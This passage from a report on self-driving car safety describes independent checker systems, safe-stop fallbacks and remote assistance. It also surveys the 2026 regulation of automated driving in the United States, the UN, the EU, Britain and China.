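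A second safeguard is a separate checker. In the design Salako and Muhammad describe, one channel proposes a path, another approves or rejects it, and a fallback channel brings the car to a safe state after a rejection. Waymo's validation layer has a similar role and itself uses AI. A checker adds little if it fails in the same situations as the main model. If both rely on the same detections, neither will account for a person whom the sensors recorded but the software failed to detect.

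A checker's effectiveness is also hard to measure. When it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulator.

Most of these safeguards end in a safe stop or a request for help, and both can fail, as the Cruise crash and the school-bus violation of January 2026 showed. In a commentary, Streetsblog USA argues that regulators should test these limits too. Manufacturers would have to identify when ordinary traffic rules conflict with emergency directions and show what the car does when its confidence drops. Remote helpers would have defined powers, and companies would log what the helpers authorise. These proposals address the incidents more directly than another test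 of ordinary driving would, but a safe default is useful only if the car recognises that it needs one.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison announced plans in July 2026 for tests of driving competency, which must be objective, practicable and repeatable. A consortium run with the engineering organisation SAE is to develop the first standards within a year and finish its work within three. Repeatable tests are fair and easy to enforce, but developers can learn the test situations and train for them, so the tests are better at setting a minimum than at finding unknown hazards.

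In June, NHTSA also withdrew a proposed oversight programme called AV STEP, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency's current proposals mostly adapt equipment rules to cars without drivers. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists an October proposal on lighting and a workshop on December 1–2 about exemptions and new guidance. That guidance will be voluntary. Its planned topics include emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

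Zoox's exemption from eight vehicle standards is the closest legal equivalent to staged release. It lets the company deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. NHTSA issues operational authorisations that it can update and expand as the driving system matures (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and the agency can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems (Carrier Management, 2026).

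The United Nations rules rely on the safety case. In June 2026, governments approved two parallel texts, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety management throughout the system's life and credible test environments, including simulators. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft technical regulation, adds that manufacturers must monitor cars in service and report safety-relevant events. The draft sets no numerical performance limits. Morrison considers the framework not specific enough for US law, which requires objective standards.

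The UN draft requires more than good average performance. A system must be free of unreasonable risk and also perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How to apply the human-driver standard is less settled. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let manufacturers compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly, as long as they explain their method.

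The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official expects it to come into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, include an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take 750 million miles without a death. For software updates, the EU applies UN Regulation 156, which requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects a vehicle's approval. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of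 careful and competent human drivers.

China's representative told a UN meeting that the country is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the UN draft (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Since 2021, China's industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. That lets regulators examine a retrained model before release, but it doesn't determine how much of the old version's record should count toward the new one's safety case. The UN's experts have not settled that either, and a list of further work published by GlobalAutoRegs in May 2026 includes "system updates and thresholds".
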